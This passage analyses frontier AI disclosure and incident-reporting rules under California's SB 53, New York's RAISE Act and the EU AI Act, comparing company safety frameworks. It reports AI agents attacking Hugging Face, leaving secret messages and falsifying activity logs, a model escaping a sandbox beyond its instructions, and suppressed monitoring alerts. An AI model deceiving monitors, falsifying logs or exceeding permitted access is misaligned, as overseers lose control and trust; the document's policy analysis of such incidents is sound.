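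A developer may publish its transparency report at the moment it releases a model, which leaves outsiders no time to challenge the report beforehand. SB 53 requires the report only when a developer deploys a model, which the act defines as making it available to a third party for any purpose other than mainly development or evaluation. A company can therefore use a model internally for months without publishing a report on it. One of the two models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 was unreleased, so SB 53 did not yet require a report on it. The public can read in a company's framework how it says it manages internal use in general, but the company sends summaries of its assessments to the state in confidence.

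### Redactions

A developer may redact either document where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal or state law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Section 22757.12 does not require the developer to show that text to anyone, so keeping it is useful mainly because an investigator might ask for it later.

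Readers learn more from a marked redaction than from silence. Dye argued that silence need not be read as bad news because outsiders can't tell whether a company has any information to withhold, and a marked redaction shows that it does. However, a developer may seldom need to redact anything. The act requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, and a company can leave an awkward detail out of a summary without marking the omission. If the omission made the summary materially misleading, the company could be violating the false-statement rule, but readers would have no way of noticing.

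### New York and Europe

New York copied this part of the Californian act almost completely. According to *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, an alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, the two laws require identical frameworks and transparency reports, with the same annual review, 30-day rule and treatment of redactions. The difference is that New York's new oversight office can add publication requirements to promote safety and transparency. It could, for example, require companies to publish the test scores behind their conclusions. The office must also publish a list of the large developers that have filed the ownership statements New York's act requires, so the public will at least know which companies consider themselves covered.

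Legislators in Michigan and Massachusetts have proposed similar bills. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, treats these bills and the measures in California, New York and Illinois as signs of an emerging consensus that developers should publish safety frameworks.

In Europe, companies report more to regulators and publish less. The AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of the content used to train it, which is more useful to copyright owners than to people concerned about weapons. For models with systemic risk, signatories of the Code of Practice's safety chapter send the AI Office a framework and a Model Report. They must publish summarised versions of these only where doing so is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove material that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive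 commercial information.

OpenAI's 20-page *Frontier Governance Framework* is the company's complete frontier AI framework in California. In Europe, OpenAI describes the same text as the "publicly available summary" of a separate Safety and Security Framework. Californians can therefore read everything that binds OpenAI under SB 53, but only because SB 53 binds it to the text it treats as a summary in Europe.

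### Two companies, four documents

Anthropic was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before the law took effect. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026, though its older Preparedness Framework had been public since 2023.

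Anthropic and OpenAI now each have a compliance framework and a separate voluntary policy. Anthropic said in December that its compliance framework would cover SB 53 and other legal requirements, while its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from September 2023, would remain voluntary and reflect what the company thinks best practice should be. OpenAI (2026) likewise said that its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. There are good reasons to keep the documents separate. The companies use "catastrophic risk" differently from the Californian statute, and a company may set more ambitious goals if it cannot be fined for missing them. But it can then weaken its voluntary policy without triggering the 30-day duty.

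The companies' thresholds for chemical and biological weapons show how much discretion the law leaves developers. OpenAI's thresholds are in its SB 53 framework. Anthropic has announced that its compliance framework also sorts models into tiers, and version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines two thresholds for the same danger. The table therefore compares OpenAI's wording, which has legal force, with voluntary wording from Anthropic.

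| | OpenAI, SB 53 framework | Anthropic, voluntary policy, version 3.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whom the model helps at the lower threshold | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree |
| What they could then do | Create known biological or chemical threats | Create or obtain, and deploy, weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage |
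| Baseline for comparison | Tools available in 2021 | None in the definition |
| Upper threshold | An expert could develop a highly dangerous new threat, or the model could make a regulated or new biological agent without human help | Well-supported teams could obtain weapons far more damaging than COVID-19 |
| What the company promises at the lower threshold | "Appropriate" safeguards, and no release if the remaining risk is unacceptable | Named protections at least as strong as its current ones, including filters, access controls and bug bounties |

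OpenAI's thresholds look easier to reach. A model that helped a chemistry graduate make a toxin, but not spread it, would cross OpenAI's lower threshold and might not cross Anthropic's. OpenAI's example of a new threat is one comparable to agents in the most dangerous official class, such as anthrax and smallpox, while Anthropic's upper threshold requires potential damage far beyond that of a pandemic that killed millions. But Anthropic is more specific about what it will do when a model crosses the lower threshold, so which policy is stricter depends on whether an early trigger or a definite response matters more to the reader.

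Neither company attaches a number to its thresholds. OpenAI says it decides in advance which test results would suggest that a model has reached a new tier, but its framework does not list those results, and the final decision is a "holistic judgment". An outsider who knew a model's test scores couldn't tell from the framework which tier it belonged in.

The two SB 53 frameworks also cover different risks. Anthropic's announcement lists cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage by AI systems; and loss of control. OpenAI includes harmful manipulation, as the European Code requires, but sets no tiers for it and calls its approach exploratory. OpenAI's framework covers models it has deployed externally and, "in some cases", models it uses internally, for the risk that they get around oversight. SB 53 mentions that risk only as one example of what a company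 must manage when it uses its own models. An assessment limited to that risk would not cover staff misusing an unreleased model.

### Whether disclosure improved

The best evidence on the quality of these documents predates the law. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the published frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies risks, analyses them, treats them and governs itself, and these four areas counted equally. One or two researchers scored each framework from 0% to 100% on each criterion, others reviewed the scores, and the group published its reasons for all 780 scores. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "may consider".

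The 12 companies' median total score was 18%. Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI scored 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%. All 12 scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept. A company that combined the industry's best provision on each criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median.

These marks are harsh, and the researchers acknowledge that their benchmark is aspirational. They scored the text of each framework, and the company's behaviour may be better or worse. They also checked only whether a commitment existed, not its quality, so a company could earn marks for a threshold set too high to matter. SaferAI had helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third.

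Some of another group's grades from the same period differ. Reviewers for the *AI Safety Index* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, graded eight companies' safety frameworks separately from their other safety work.

| | SaferAI's score for the framework | Future of Life Institute's grade for the framework |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
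| Meta | 21% | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C+ |
| xAI | 16% | D+ |

The two groups disagreed over Google DeepMind and Meta. SaferAI's researchers rated Meta higher because it committed more explicitly to modelling threats and monitoring released models, and they marked Google DeepMind down for wording that left it discretion. Both groups put Anthropic and OpenAI at the top, but neither gave any developer a high mark.

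SaferAI scored Anthropic's RSP of May 2025 but not the compliance framework that followed, so its figures are a baseline and can't show what the law changed. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published and updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but that the frameworks had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions.

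The timing suggests that the laws contributed to the documents' growth, although the European rules may have contributed as much as California's. But companies were already publishing safety policies before SB 53 applied to anyone. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists 12 that had done so by December 2025. Anthropic said then that the act formalised what responsible laboratories were already doing. Its RSP now promises public Risk Reports every three to six months, which include some models that it uses only internally. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI, observes that these reports contain broadly the information that SB 53 makes companies give the state in private.

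The law's clearest effect is to take away companies' options, such as releasing a model without a report, as xAI did, or withdrawing a framework. It has done much less to make the frameworks precise enough for anyone to catch a company breaking one.

### When a company changes its mind

In December 2025 Anthropic argued that SB 53 would stop companies from quietly abandoning their safety commitments as models became more capable or competition intensified. Two months later it dropped its own best-known commitment, which was not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk at an acceptable level. That commitment implied that the company would pause if its safeguards fell short. Version 3.0 of the RSP, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed this language. It also moved the strictest security measures, which would protect a model's weights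 from theft by governments, from Anthropic's own commitments to a list of recommendations for the whole industry.

Anthropic (2026) published its reasons for the change the same day. It said that the old thresholds had proved more ambiguous than it expected, that governments had moved slowly, and that one company could not meet the most demanding requirements alone. In the policy, Anthropic argued that the world might end up less safe if it paused while less careful rivals carried on.

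Anthropic also admitted in its explanation that its models now passed most of the quick tests for biological knowledge. As a result, it said, it could no longer argue strongly that the risks from a given model were low, though it could not show that they were high either. This admission is more informative than an ordinary reassurance, since a company interested only in selling its models would have little reason to volunteer it.

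Anthropic's other reasons are harder to weigh. Outsiders can confirm that Congress had passed no frontier AI law, and Anthropic cited a RAND study that judged the highest security standard currently impossible. But only Anthropic could say how close its models had come to its thresholds, and its conclusion was commercially convenient. A company that simply wanted to keep releasing models would probably have made the same argument about its rivals.

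The explanation was also incomplete. Williams and Freund found that version 3.0 had removed radiological and nuclear risks and references to cyber operations from the policy without giving a reason. (Anthropic's SB 53 framework, as the company described it in December, covers all of these.) They also noted the loss of a promise. Under the old policy, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to develop an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risk that the model would pursue goals of its own. On 10 February, in its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold but that ruling it out was increasingly difficult. Two weeks later it replaced the threshold with a higher one and dropped the commitment.

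That sequence doesn't show that Anthropic moved the line to avoid the work. It had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, and the new Risk Reports may cover some of the same ground. But the connection would have been hard to see from the announcement alone. Anthropic published documents marking the exact changes for versions 3.1 to 3.3 but not for the complete rewrite, so outsiders had to compare the two texts to find it.

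Williams and Freund began with a "rather negative" view and became more favourable after studying the new policy. They decided it was better for the company to admit that it was unlikely to keep a commitment than to pretend otherwise, though they pointed out that Anthropic would still largely be assessing its own work. The Future of Life Institute's summer recommendations ask Anthropic to reverse changes made in version 3.0. The main benefit of the explanation was that both groups could base their arguments on a published text. Readers also got Anthropic to define the new research threshold more clearly in version 3.1, in April, and to state that it remained free to pause whenever it thought it should.

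Little of this is due to SB 53. Anthropic had named a different document as its framework under the act, so the 30-day duty does not appear to have applied to the RSP, and the company had publicly explained its changes since before the law existed. The duty should matter more for companies without that habit. In 2025, xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version, released in August, had none. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that Grok 4, released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking ability. If xAI removed thresholds from its SB 53 framework today, it would have to publish a reason, and readers could compare that reason with the model's results.

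The reason might not tell readers much, because the act does not say how detailed a justification must be. When Anthropic changed its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons in version 3.3 in May 2026, it explained the change in its log in a single clause, saying the revision would "better track the threat model of concern".

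## What developers must file in confidence, and who reads it

SB 53 requires no public report on a model until its developer releases it, but a company's own use of an unreleased model can be riskier than its customers' use of a released one. Engineers may let a model work directly on the company's code and computers, which no customer could do. If the model also helps build its successor, its mistakes could end up in a system that millions of people later use.

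*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, published on 18 November 2026, recommends that California have the power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. The announcement also cites "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. A model could do either of these things before it has any customers.

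California, New York and the EU each require companies to send a government office material that the public does not see. The two states ask specifically about internal use, while the EU asks for much more detail, mainly about models that are about to go on the market.

### Summaries of internal-use risk

A large frontier developer must send the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from using its frontier models inside the company. This duty covers only assessments the developer has actually made, and the California Legislature prescribed no test, list of questions or minimum number of assessments. A company that never examined what its unreleased model could do on the company's own network would therefore have nothing to summarise.

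The main protection against this is the published framework. In it, the company must describe how it assesses and manages risk from internal use, and it must then follow what it wrote. A company that promised to assess every model before its engineers used it would break the law by skipping an assessment. OpenAI's framework covers internally used models only "in some cases", so OpenAI may owe the state fewer summaries than a company that made a broader promise.

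If Cal OES receives no summary about an AI model, either the developer made no assessment or it is breaking the law by withholding the summary. The office cannot easily tell which because, as in Dye's model of disclosure, it does not know what the developer knows.

The Legislature also left "internal use" undefined. *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025), a post on the technology law blog Inside Global Tech, suggests that the phrase may refer to updates or modifications to a model. That reading seems too narrow, because the act elsewhere refers to a decision to use a model "extensively internally" and gives a model circumventing oversight as an example of an internal-use risk. The phrase more plausibly covers any work that a company's own people or systems do with a model. A company might still argue that testing a model is different from using it, which would matter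 for incidents like the Hugging Face breach, which began in a test.

Summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and sends to Cal OES in writing. A company that assessed a model the day after filing could wait almost three months to report the assessment, or almost a year on a yearly schedule. SB 53 does not give Cal OES the power to reject a schedule, so a court would probably have to decide whether an unusually slow one was reasonable.

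The confidential summaries can lack detail as well as arrive late, because the act doesn't list what they must contain. A large developer's public transparency reports, by contrast, must include the results of its risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which rewrote the RAISE Act, imposes almost the same duty, but a developer can use a different schedule only if the state's new AI office agrees to its request.

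### What Europe asks for

Signatories of the Code's safety chapter send the AI Office two documents, the first of which is the framework. A provider must have it ready within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model has reached the systemic-risk threshold, and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. The provider must then send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

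The framework resembles the one California requires, but the Code specifies its contents in more detail. The company must define tiers of risk and its criteria for deciding that a risk is acceptable. It must describe the safeguards it would need at each tier, estimate when it will reach the next one, and explain who in the company is responsible for what. It must reassess the framework at least once a year.

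The Model Report covers a single model and should reach the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. The company describes how it built the model, what the model can do and how the model tends to behave. It also sets out its risk estimates and safeguards, and includes test results with random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, along with any reports from independent evaluators. If it used no independent evaluators, it must explain why.

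The company must also justify its decision to go ahead by arguing that the remaining risks are acceptable and identifying foreseeable conditions under which that argument would no longer hold. This may be the most useful part of the file, because the AI Office can later check whether those conditions have occurred. Suppose a company argued that its model's hacking ability was acceptable because the model could not work unsupervised for more than an hour without failing. If an outside researcher later watched it work unsupervised for a day without failing, the AI Office would know that the argument no longer held.

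A company must update the Model Report when it has reason to think its justification no longer holds. It must update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when nothing has changed. The Code also lets a company send the full report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim report with its reasons for going ahead with the release and the AI Office considers that the company is acting in good faith. The AI Office might therefore not see the full evidence until three weeks after the public gets the model.

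A European Model Report is far more detailed than a Californian summary, but it comes later in the model's life. A company need not write one for a model that it never puts on the market, whereas California's summaries cover unreleased models. According to the AI Act's recitals, which explain how the law is meant to work, a company's use of its own model does not count as putting it on the market if the use is purely internal, is not essential to providing a product or service to others and does not affect people's rights. It is unclear whether an unreleased model that writes much of the code for a company's products meets these conditions.

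### Who owns the developer

New York requires a filing that California and the EU do not. From January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, according to the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). The statement must give every name under which the company does business, its main address and its New York offices, three people officials can contact, and its principal owners. The company must renew it every two years, or sooner if the model changes owners or other information in the statement changes materially.

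A private company must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did so in the previous five years. If the company or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, it need only name owners of at least 50%. For example, a private developer with investors holding 27%, 9% and 4% would have to name the first two, but if it went public, it would no longer have to name any of them.

The names could help officials interpret a developer's other reports, because they show who stands to gain from them. For example, an investor who also owned part of a rival might change the company's incentives. But the statement doesn't cover debts, major customers or contracts, which could matter just as much.

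### The offices that receive the filings

| | Cal OES | New York's new office | EU AI Office |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main confidential filings | Internal-use summaries and incident reports | Internal-use summaries and incident reports | Frameworks, Model Reports and incident reports |
| Source of money | State's General Fund | Charges on large frontier developers | EU budget |
| Power to demand more | None in SB 53 | Can write rules that add reporting requirements | Can demand documents and information, and test models |
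| Sharing of risk assessments | SB 53 does not expressly allow it | May send them to other government bodies | The AI Act protects trade secrets and other confidential information |

Cal OES, California's disaster agency, coordinates the response to major emergencies, distributes grants, runs the emergency telephone system and oversees the state's cybersecurity centre. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, that centre hosts the SB 53 portal, where developers file their summaries and incident reports and the public can also report incidents.

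Governor Newsom's proposed budget for 2026–27 gave the agency $3 billion and 1,914 positions, including $618,000 a year and two positions for SB 53, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). By comparison, the proposal gave the agency $668,000 and three positions to help cities and counties plan for evacuating pets. The stated purpose of the SB 53 money was to set up the two reporting channels, and the agenda does not mention analysing the reports. The state's Department of Justice, whose attorney general enforces the act, would get eight positions and $2.2 million.

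Two people could probably read all the summaries. If five companies each filed every three months on three models, Cal OES would receive 60 a year, or little more than one a week. Judging them is harder, because one might depend on virology and the next on whether a model had deceived the software monitoring it. Cal OES has some relevant expertise because Michael Chen, who co-wrote *Trust but Verify* with Singer and Ziosi, now works there. But one specialist could hardly cover every field the summaries might involve.

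Even an excellent staff would have few legal tools. SB 53 requires Cal OES to review the incident reports that developers submit, but it does not require anyone to review the internal-use summaries. It also does not let the office inspect a company or demand the assessment behind a summary. If a developer wrote only that it had assessed the risk and found it acceptable, Cal OES could ask for the evidence, but the developer could decline. Under this part of the act, the office can write regulations only to let developers follow an equivalent federal incident-reporting standard instead. No such standard existed as of May 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk's *New York joins California in regulating development of frontier AI models* (2026).

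California may strengthen its position. In September 2026 Newsom ordered Cal OES and the Government Operations Agency to recommend changes, including independent verification of companies' frameworks (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The November recommendations go further, calling for independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment, and for transparency about automated AI research. They are not law, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say the design choices California still has to make include how to decide which incident reports need attention first.

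New York put its office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurance companies. The department has long experience reading confidential filings from reluctant firms, but not judging AI models. According to Davis Polk, the office did not yet have a name in May. The RAISE Act does not set the office's staffing or budget, but it requires large developers to pay its operating costs in proportionate shares. If five developers split a $5 million budget equally, each would pay $1 million, or at most 0.2% of its annual revenue. New York could therefore afford a much larger staff than California has proposed without using taxpayers' money. With so few funders, however, the office risks hearing complaints about its costs from all of them.

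The New York office will also have more power than Cal OES. It can write rules requiring further reports, and the act's examples include information gathered after an incident and copies of the companies' frameworks. It could use that power to specify what an internal-use summary must contain. But the office has no explicit right to enter a company and examine its records, so it too would depend on the company to describe its own evidence accurately.

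The EU AI Office is the best equipped of the three. In 2025 the European Commission said the office had more than 125 staff, including technical specialists, lawyers and economists. Many work on research funding and industrial policy, but even if only one in five worked on the safety of advanced models, that would be 25 people. A scientific panel of independent experts can also alert the office to risks. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from a provider, fine it for refusing, and test its models itself, so a company that sends the AI Office a vague Model Report can expect questions it has to answer.

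### What the public will see

Both states exempt the internal-use summaries and incident reports from their public-records laws, which normally let anyone request government documents. The exemptions do not expire, so a journalist could not use those laws to get a summary even ten years later. New York's exemption also covers reports that its office passes to other government bodies.

The exemption in the New York State Senate's bill refers to internal-use reports filed under section 1421, but the duty to file them is in section 1422. The drafters seem to have followed California's act, which puts the duty in its equivalent of section 1421. A court would probably treat this as a mistake, but a journalist could argue that the exemption does not cover the reports. The exemption does not mention the ownership statements, so the public may be able to obtain those.

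SB 53 also restricts what officials may share. Cal OES and the attorney general may send incident reports and employees' reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. The law does not include internal-use summaries among the documents they may send, and it tells Cal OES to restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to know. The legislators who will decide whether to tighten the law may therefore never read them. It is also unclear whether Cal OES may give them to the attorney general, who would need them to show that a developer had told the state and the public different things. New York avoids this problem by telling its office to consider sending the summaries to the state's attorney general.

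The public will get a yearly report instead. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the governor an anonymised, aggregated account of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. Johnson (2025), a reporter for the news site CalMatters, pointed out that the public will not learn from it which models pose a threat. Only a handful of companies are above the thresholds, so even an anonymous description could reveal who was involved, and Cal OES therefore has a reason to keep the details vague. A count of four incidents might mean that four companies had one each or that one company had four, and those would call for very different responses.

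The Californian report need not cover the internal-use summaries, even in aggregate. New York's reports are due from January 2028, a year later, and will be broader. They must include any recommended changes to the law and whatever information the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. The office could therefore use its reports to describe what the summaries had in common.

There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. A detailed account of how a model got around its developer's monitoring could help someone else's model do the same. The California Legislature justified its exemption by saying that the filings might contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

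Confidentiality may also make developers more candid. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, people confess only if the penalty for confessing is low enough. The bad publicity from admitting that an unreleased model had escaped its controls could be a heavy penalty. A regulator can prevent much of that publicity by keeping the admission confidential.

Confidentiality makes it less risky for companies to report truthfully, but it also makes a false report less likely to be caught. Rivals, academics and former employees can all read a company's published framework and might notice a false claim in it. A confidential summary filed in California might have two readers, neither of whom could inspect the company. Confidentiality works best when the reader can check the facts, so it is easier to defend in the EU than in California.

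Williams and Freund say that Anthropic's public Risk Reports cover much the same ground as the confidential summaries, which suggests that companies could publish more than the law requires. Anthropic may still be franker in private. Cal OES could check by comparing a summary with the public report on the same model, but nobody outside the government could, so the argument that secrecy produces franker filings is hard to test.

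The states could also publish a list of which developers had filed summaries, when, and about how many models, without disclosing the summaries' contents. The list would reveal little that rivals could use, but readers could see from it whether a company had assessed its unreleased models at all, even if the company had said nothing publicly. SB 53 does not provide for such a list, but New York's office could probably require one under its power to add publication requirements.

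## Which incidents must be reported, and how soon

Incident reports are easier to check than the internal-use summaries, which cover harm that a company thinks its models might cause. An incident has already happened, and a victim may have noticed it or kept records of it. But the developer decides whether an event meets the legal definition, and several of the best-known incidents of 2026 probably did not meet California's.

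### What counts in California

SB 53 requires every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, to report critical safety incidents to Cal OES. The California Legislature listed four kinds:

1. access to a frontier model's weights without permission, including changing or copying them, if it leads to a death or an injury;
2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true;
3. "loss of control" of a frontier model that kills or injures someone;
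4. a frontier model's use of "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring" that the developer relies on, if this happens outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour and shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Anyone with a model's weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's safeguards, so stealing the weights creates a danger from the day it happens. But the developer does not have to report the theft until it leads to a death or an injury. By then the thief would be running the model on other computers, and the developer might never learn that the theft had led to the harm.

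A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage, so many serious harms don't qualify. Suppose a man follows a model's instructions for making a toxin and kills ten people with it. Nobody stole the weights, the model did what its user asked, and it did not deceive its developer, so on the most natural reading the developer does not have to report the deaths to California. The state could argue that ten deaths are a foreseeable catastrophe on a smaller scale, but a court might not accept that.

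The act does not define loss of control. At least eight states are suing OpenAI over harm from ChatGPT, and their claims include that the chatbot coached people to kill themselves, according to the Associated Press. Even if it did, OpenAI could still have changed the chatbot, switched it off or blocked the user. The company could therefore argue that it never lost control and owed California no incident report about the deaths.

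Only the clause on deception applies when nobody has come to harm, and it is the hardest to interpret, partly because it has an exception for tests. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that in April a researcher asked an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model to try to escape from an isolated system and report back if it succeeded. The model did so, then went further than asked and reached the wider internet. The exception would probably cover any deception the researcher had invited, but perhaps not what the model did afterwards.

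The phrase "materially increased" is also unclear. Suppose an incident led a company to raise its estimate of the chance that its model would contribute to a catastrophe in a given year from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. The estimated risk would have risen tenfold, but by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The act does not specify whether the relative or the absolute increase matters, and few companies could put a number on the risk.

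SB 53's chapter on employees defines "critical safety incident" more widely, to include a theft of weights that only damages property. But that chapter uses the term to identify which employees it protects, so the wider definition does not require any more reports.

### New York and Europe

New York's list has the same four kinds of incident, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The firm's summary of the deception clause does not mention California's exception for tests, but New York copied so much of California's text that it probably kept the exception. Otherwise, a company would have to report some deceptions that it had provoked on purpose.

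The EU AI Act has a much lower threshold for harm, because a single death is enough. It defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Every provider of a model with systemic risk must track serious incidents, document them and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay". The safety chapter of the Code of Practice adds serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and the copying of a model's weights by a thief or by the model itself.

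The differences are easiest to see with invented events.

| Event | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | The EU Code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A spy copies a model's weights, and nobody is hurt | No report | Report within 5 days |
| A user kills ten people with a toxin that a model helped to make | Probably no report | Report within 10 days |
| A model permanently disables a city's water plant, injuring nobody and causing $200 million of damage | No report, unless it also deceived its developer | Report within 2 days |
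| A model hides its actions from its developer during ordinary work, harming nobody | Report, if this demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | No report |

The European definition covers far more than the American ones, but it leaves out some of what they cover. Only the state laws treat catching a model in a deception as an incident in itself, though a company might learn a great deal from it about how dangerous the model is.

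### Deadlines

| | California | New York | EU Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First report | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining that an incident has occurred, or after learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one has | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for the other kinds of harm |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | No separate rule |
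| Follow-up | Amended report, optional | Amended report, optional | Update every 4 weeks until the incident is over; final report within 60 days after that |

New York's act sets out both starting points but does not say which one governs when they differ. The earlier one makes more sense, because a company could otherwise delay its report by delaying the determination. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident, so a company that had noticed something odd could argue that it discovered an incident only when its investigation ended. The Code leaves less room for this argument because its deadlines run from when a company becomes aware of its model's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to start them.

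The Code binds only the companies that signed its safety chapter. Meta did not sign, so it has to meet the Act's vaguer requirement to report incidents without undue delay.

In both states, the 24-hour rule applies only to an event that is already a critical safety incident, so it mainly helps when harm has started and more may follow. If a model broke into a hospital's network and could switch off equipment at any moment, this would not count as a loss of control under either act until somebody was injured. Before then, neither law would require the company to warn anyone unless the model had also deceived its developer.

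In New York, a company that warns the police within 24 hours must still report to the state's new AI office within 72 hours, according to Wiley. California's law makes its 15-day reporting duty "subject to" its 24-hour one. A company could read that as a choice between the two, although the drafters probably meant both to apply.

### What goes in a report

An incident report in California must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it was associated with internal use of a model. New York requires the same information. A company could supply all of this in a paragraph without saying who was harmed, what caused the incident or what it has done to prevent another. It may amend the report if it learns more later, but it does not have to.

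Signatories of the Code have to explain much more. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists the required contents: a timeline, the harm, the people affected, the chain of events, the model's role, the corrective action and a root cause analysis. The four-weekly updates let a company file early and add the causes later. California gives companies more time to prepare a first report but requires less information. New York's office can at least write rules that require more information after an incident.

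Both states let a developer follow a federal reporting rule instead of the state's. The state office must first designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is at least substantially equivalent to the state's reporting requirements and is intended to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk. The developer then declares that it will follow the federal rule. After that, breaking the rule violates state law, so voluntary federal guidance could become enforceable against a company that makes this declaration.

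Under this arrangement, New York requires developers to send the state a copy of each federal report when they file it. California has no such requirement, and the federal rule need not involve reporting to the state, so Cal OES could approve a federal rule and stop receiving reports from the companies that follow it. Its yearly report to the Legislature covers only incidents it has reviewed, so it would leave out those companies' incidents. The situation has not arisen in either state, because there is no suitable federal rule to designate.

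### Three incidents at OpenAI

OpenAI disclosed three incidents in 2026 that show how the definitions work in practice. The table gives the latest date a report on each incident would have been due if it had qualified. New York's dates are hypothetical even for a qualifying incident, because its law was not yet in force.

| | Attack on Hugging Face | Australian Medicare website | Suppressed monitoring alerts |
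| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| When it happened | July | June | Not public |
| When OpenAI knew | By 21 July | Some time in August | By early October |
| Due under New York's 72 hours | 24 July | 4 August to 3 September | By mid-October |
| Due under the Code's 5 days for cybersecurity breaches | 26 July | 6 August to 5 September | By mid-October |
| Due under California's 15 days | 5 August | 16 August to 15 September | Before the end of October |
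| What OpenAI did | Announced it on 21 July | Emailed the Australian government on 10 September | Published a report in early October |

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models had been responsible. OpenAI had been testing their hacking ability and had made them less likely to refuse for the test. In a statement quoted in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, OpenAI called the attack "an unprecedented cyber incident" and said its findings were preliminary.

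California's government concluded that the company did not have to report the attack. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of Cal OES, said that it "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. He was clearly right about three of the four kinds of incident, since nobody has reported a death, an injury, or damage anywhere near $1 billion.

Whether the deception clause applies is debatable. The exception for tests is narrower than KQED's account suggests. It covers only tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. An independent report published in late August, more than two weeks after Snow spoke, found that the agents had left one another secret messages and falsified parts of their activity logs. If OpenAI relied on those logs to see what the agents were doing, falsifying them looks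 very much like a deceptive technique for subverting its monitoring.

The incident would still have to demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. The act's definition of that risk includes three kinds of conduct. One is a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, which these models carried out against a real company. But the models were looking for the answers to a test, and OpenAI had weakened their tendency to refuse, so the attack is weaker evidence about the models customers use. A company could reasonably have decided in July that it did not have to report. That decision was harder to defend once the findings about the logs were public, and a cautious company would have filed a report.

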